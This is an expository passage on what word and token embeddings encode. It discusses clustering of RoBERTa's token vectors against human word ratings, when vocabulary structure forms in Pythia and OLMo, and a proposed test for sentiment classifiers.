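The hate-speech results come from the setup closest to a text classifier with skip-gram vectors, and they count against inferring a classifier's behaviour from its vectors. The vectors were frozen, so changes during fine-tuning can't explain the results. The network's first layer can still stretch some directions and shrink others, which cosine similarity between the vectors doesn't measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise measuring bias in the application itself, for instance by comparing error rates for texts about different groups.

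### Meaning in language models' token vectors

Researchers have recently studied similar questions in the embedding layers of language models, where each token also has the same vector in every sentence. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token vectors of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters with k-means, which groups vectors that lie close together. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 of the rest as clear groupings by meaning, including countries, body parts, family relations and time zones. One cluster contains "incredible", "fantastic" and "remarkable", and another "horrible", "ridiculous" and "disgusting".

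RoBERTa thus separates at least some words of praise from words of criticism without training on sentiment labels. The separation isn't complete, since a third cluster has both "sadness" and "excitement" near its centre. Grindrod and Grindrod did not cluster skip-gram vectors, so it is unclear whether RoBERTa separates these words better than skip-gram does.

Labelling clusters by eye can involve wishful thinking, so they also compared the clusters with human ratings of words. For each cluster, they calculated how probable its mix of ratings would be if its words were a random sample, and checked this against 100,000 random samples of the same size. In the "horrible" cluster, 79% of the rated words (270 of 340) scored below 4 out of 9 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words. The mix of ratings was improbable in 27 clusters for pleasantness, 60 for concreteness and 36 for the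 age at which people learn a word.

They caution that a cluster may follow some other property that correlates with the rating. They also conclude that language models need a store of word meanings to process text. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they did not alter the vectors and measure the effect on the model's output. The clusters and ratings show only that the token vectors hold readable meaning.

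*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, the study of Pythia mentioned earlier, examines when this structure forms. Papadimitriou and Prince also followed a second model, OLMo 7B. In Pythia, agreement with human similarity ratings levelled off within about the first 7% of training. The largest changes in the last 85% brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals.

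Pythia's finished vectors reflected similarity much more than relatedness. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for similar pairs, such as "car" and "truck", and 0.21 for related ones, such as "car" and "road". GloVe's correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

Papadimitriou and Prince also divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. By the end of training, only the vectors of the top 100 had lost all trace of their random starting positions, even though the other 900 words also appeared an enormous number of times in the training data.

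This last result probably carries over to small classifiers, which update most word vectors far less often than language models do. If a language model's random initial vectors leave traces in common words, a classifier's pre-trained vectors should leave much stronger ones in all but the words most important to its task. Most words should therefore keep their familiar neighbours after fine-tuning, whether or not the classifier uses those similarities.

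The early growth of general structure is less likely to carry over from language models to sentiment classifiers. Learning to predict thousands of different tokens pushes a language model to separate countries from body parts and nouns from verbs. A sentiment classifier predicts only two labels, and if it simply averages the word vectors, each training step can move them only along a single line. A classifier that starts from random vectors is therefore unlikely to form a cluster of time zones. If a fine-tuned classifier has such a cluster, it almost certainly comes from pre-training.

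One could easily apply the clustering test to a sentiment classifier. This would mean clustering its word vectors before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after training from a random start, and counting the clusters whose ratings are unlikely to arise by chance. More clusters should stand out for pleasantness if the vectors have adapted to the task. Concreteness has little to do with whether a review is favourable, so the count for that rating would show how much general meaning remains. Running the same test on the first layer's responses would show how much of that meaning reaches the rest of the classifier.
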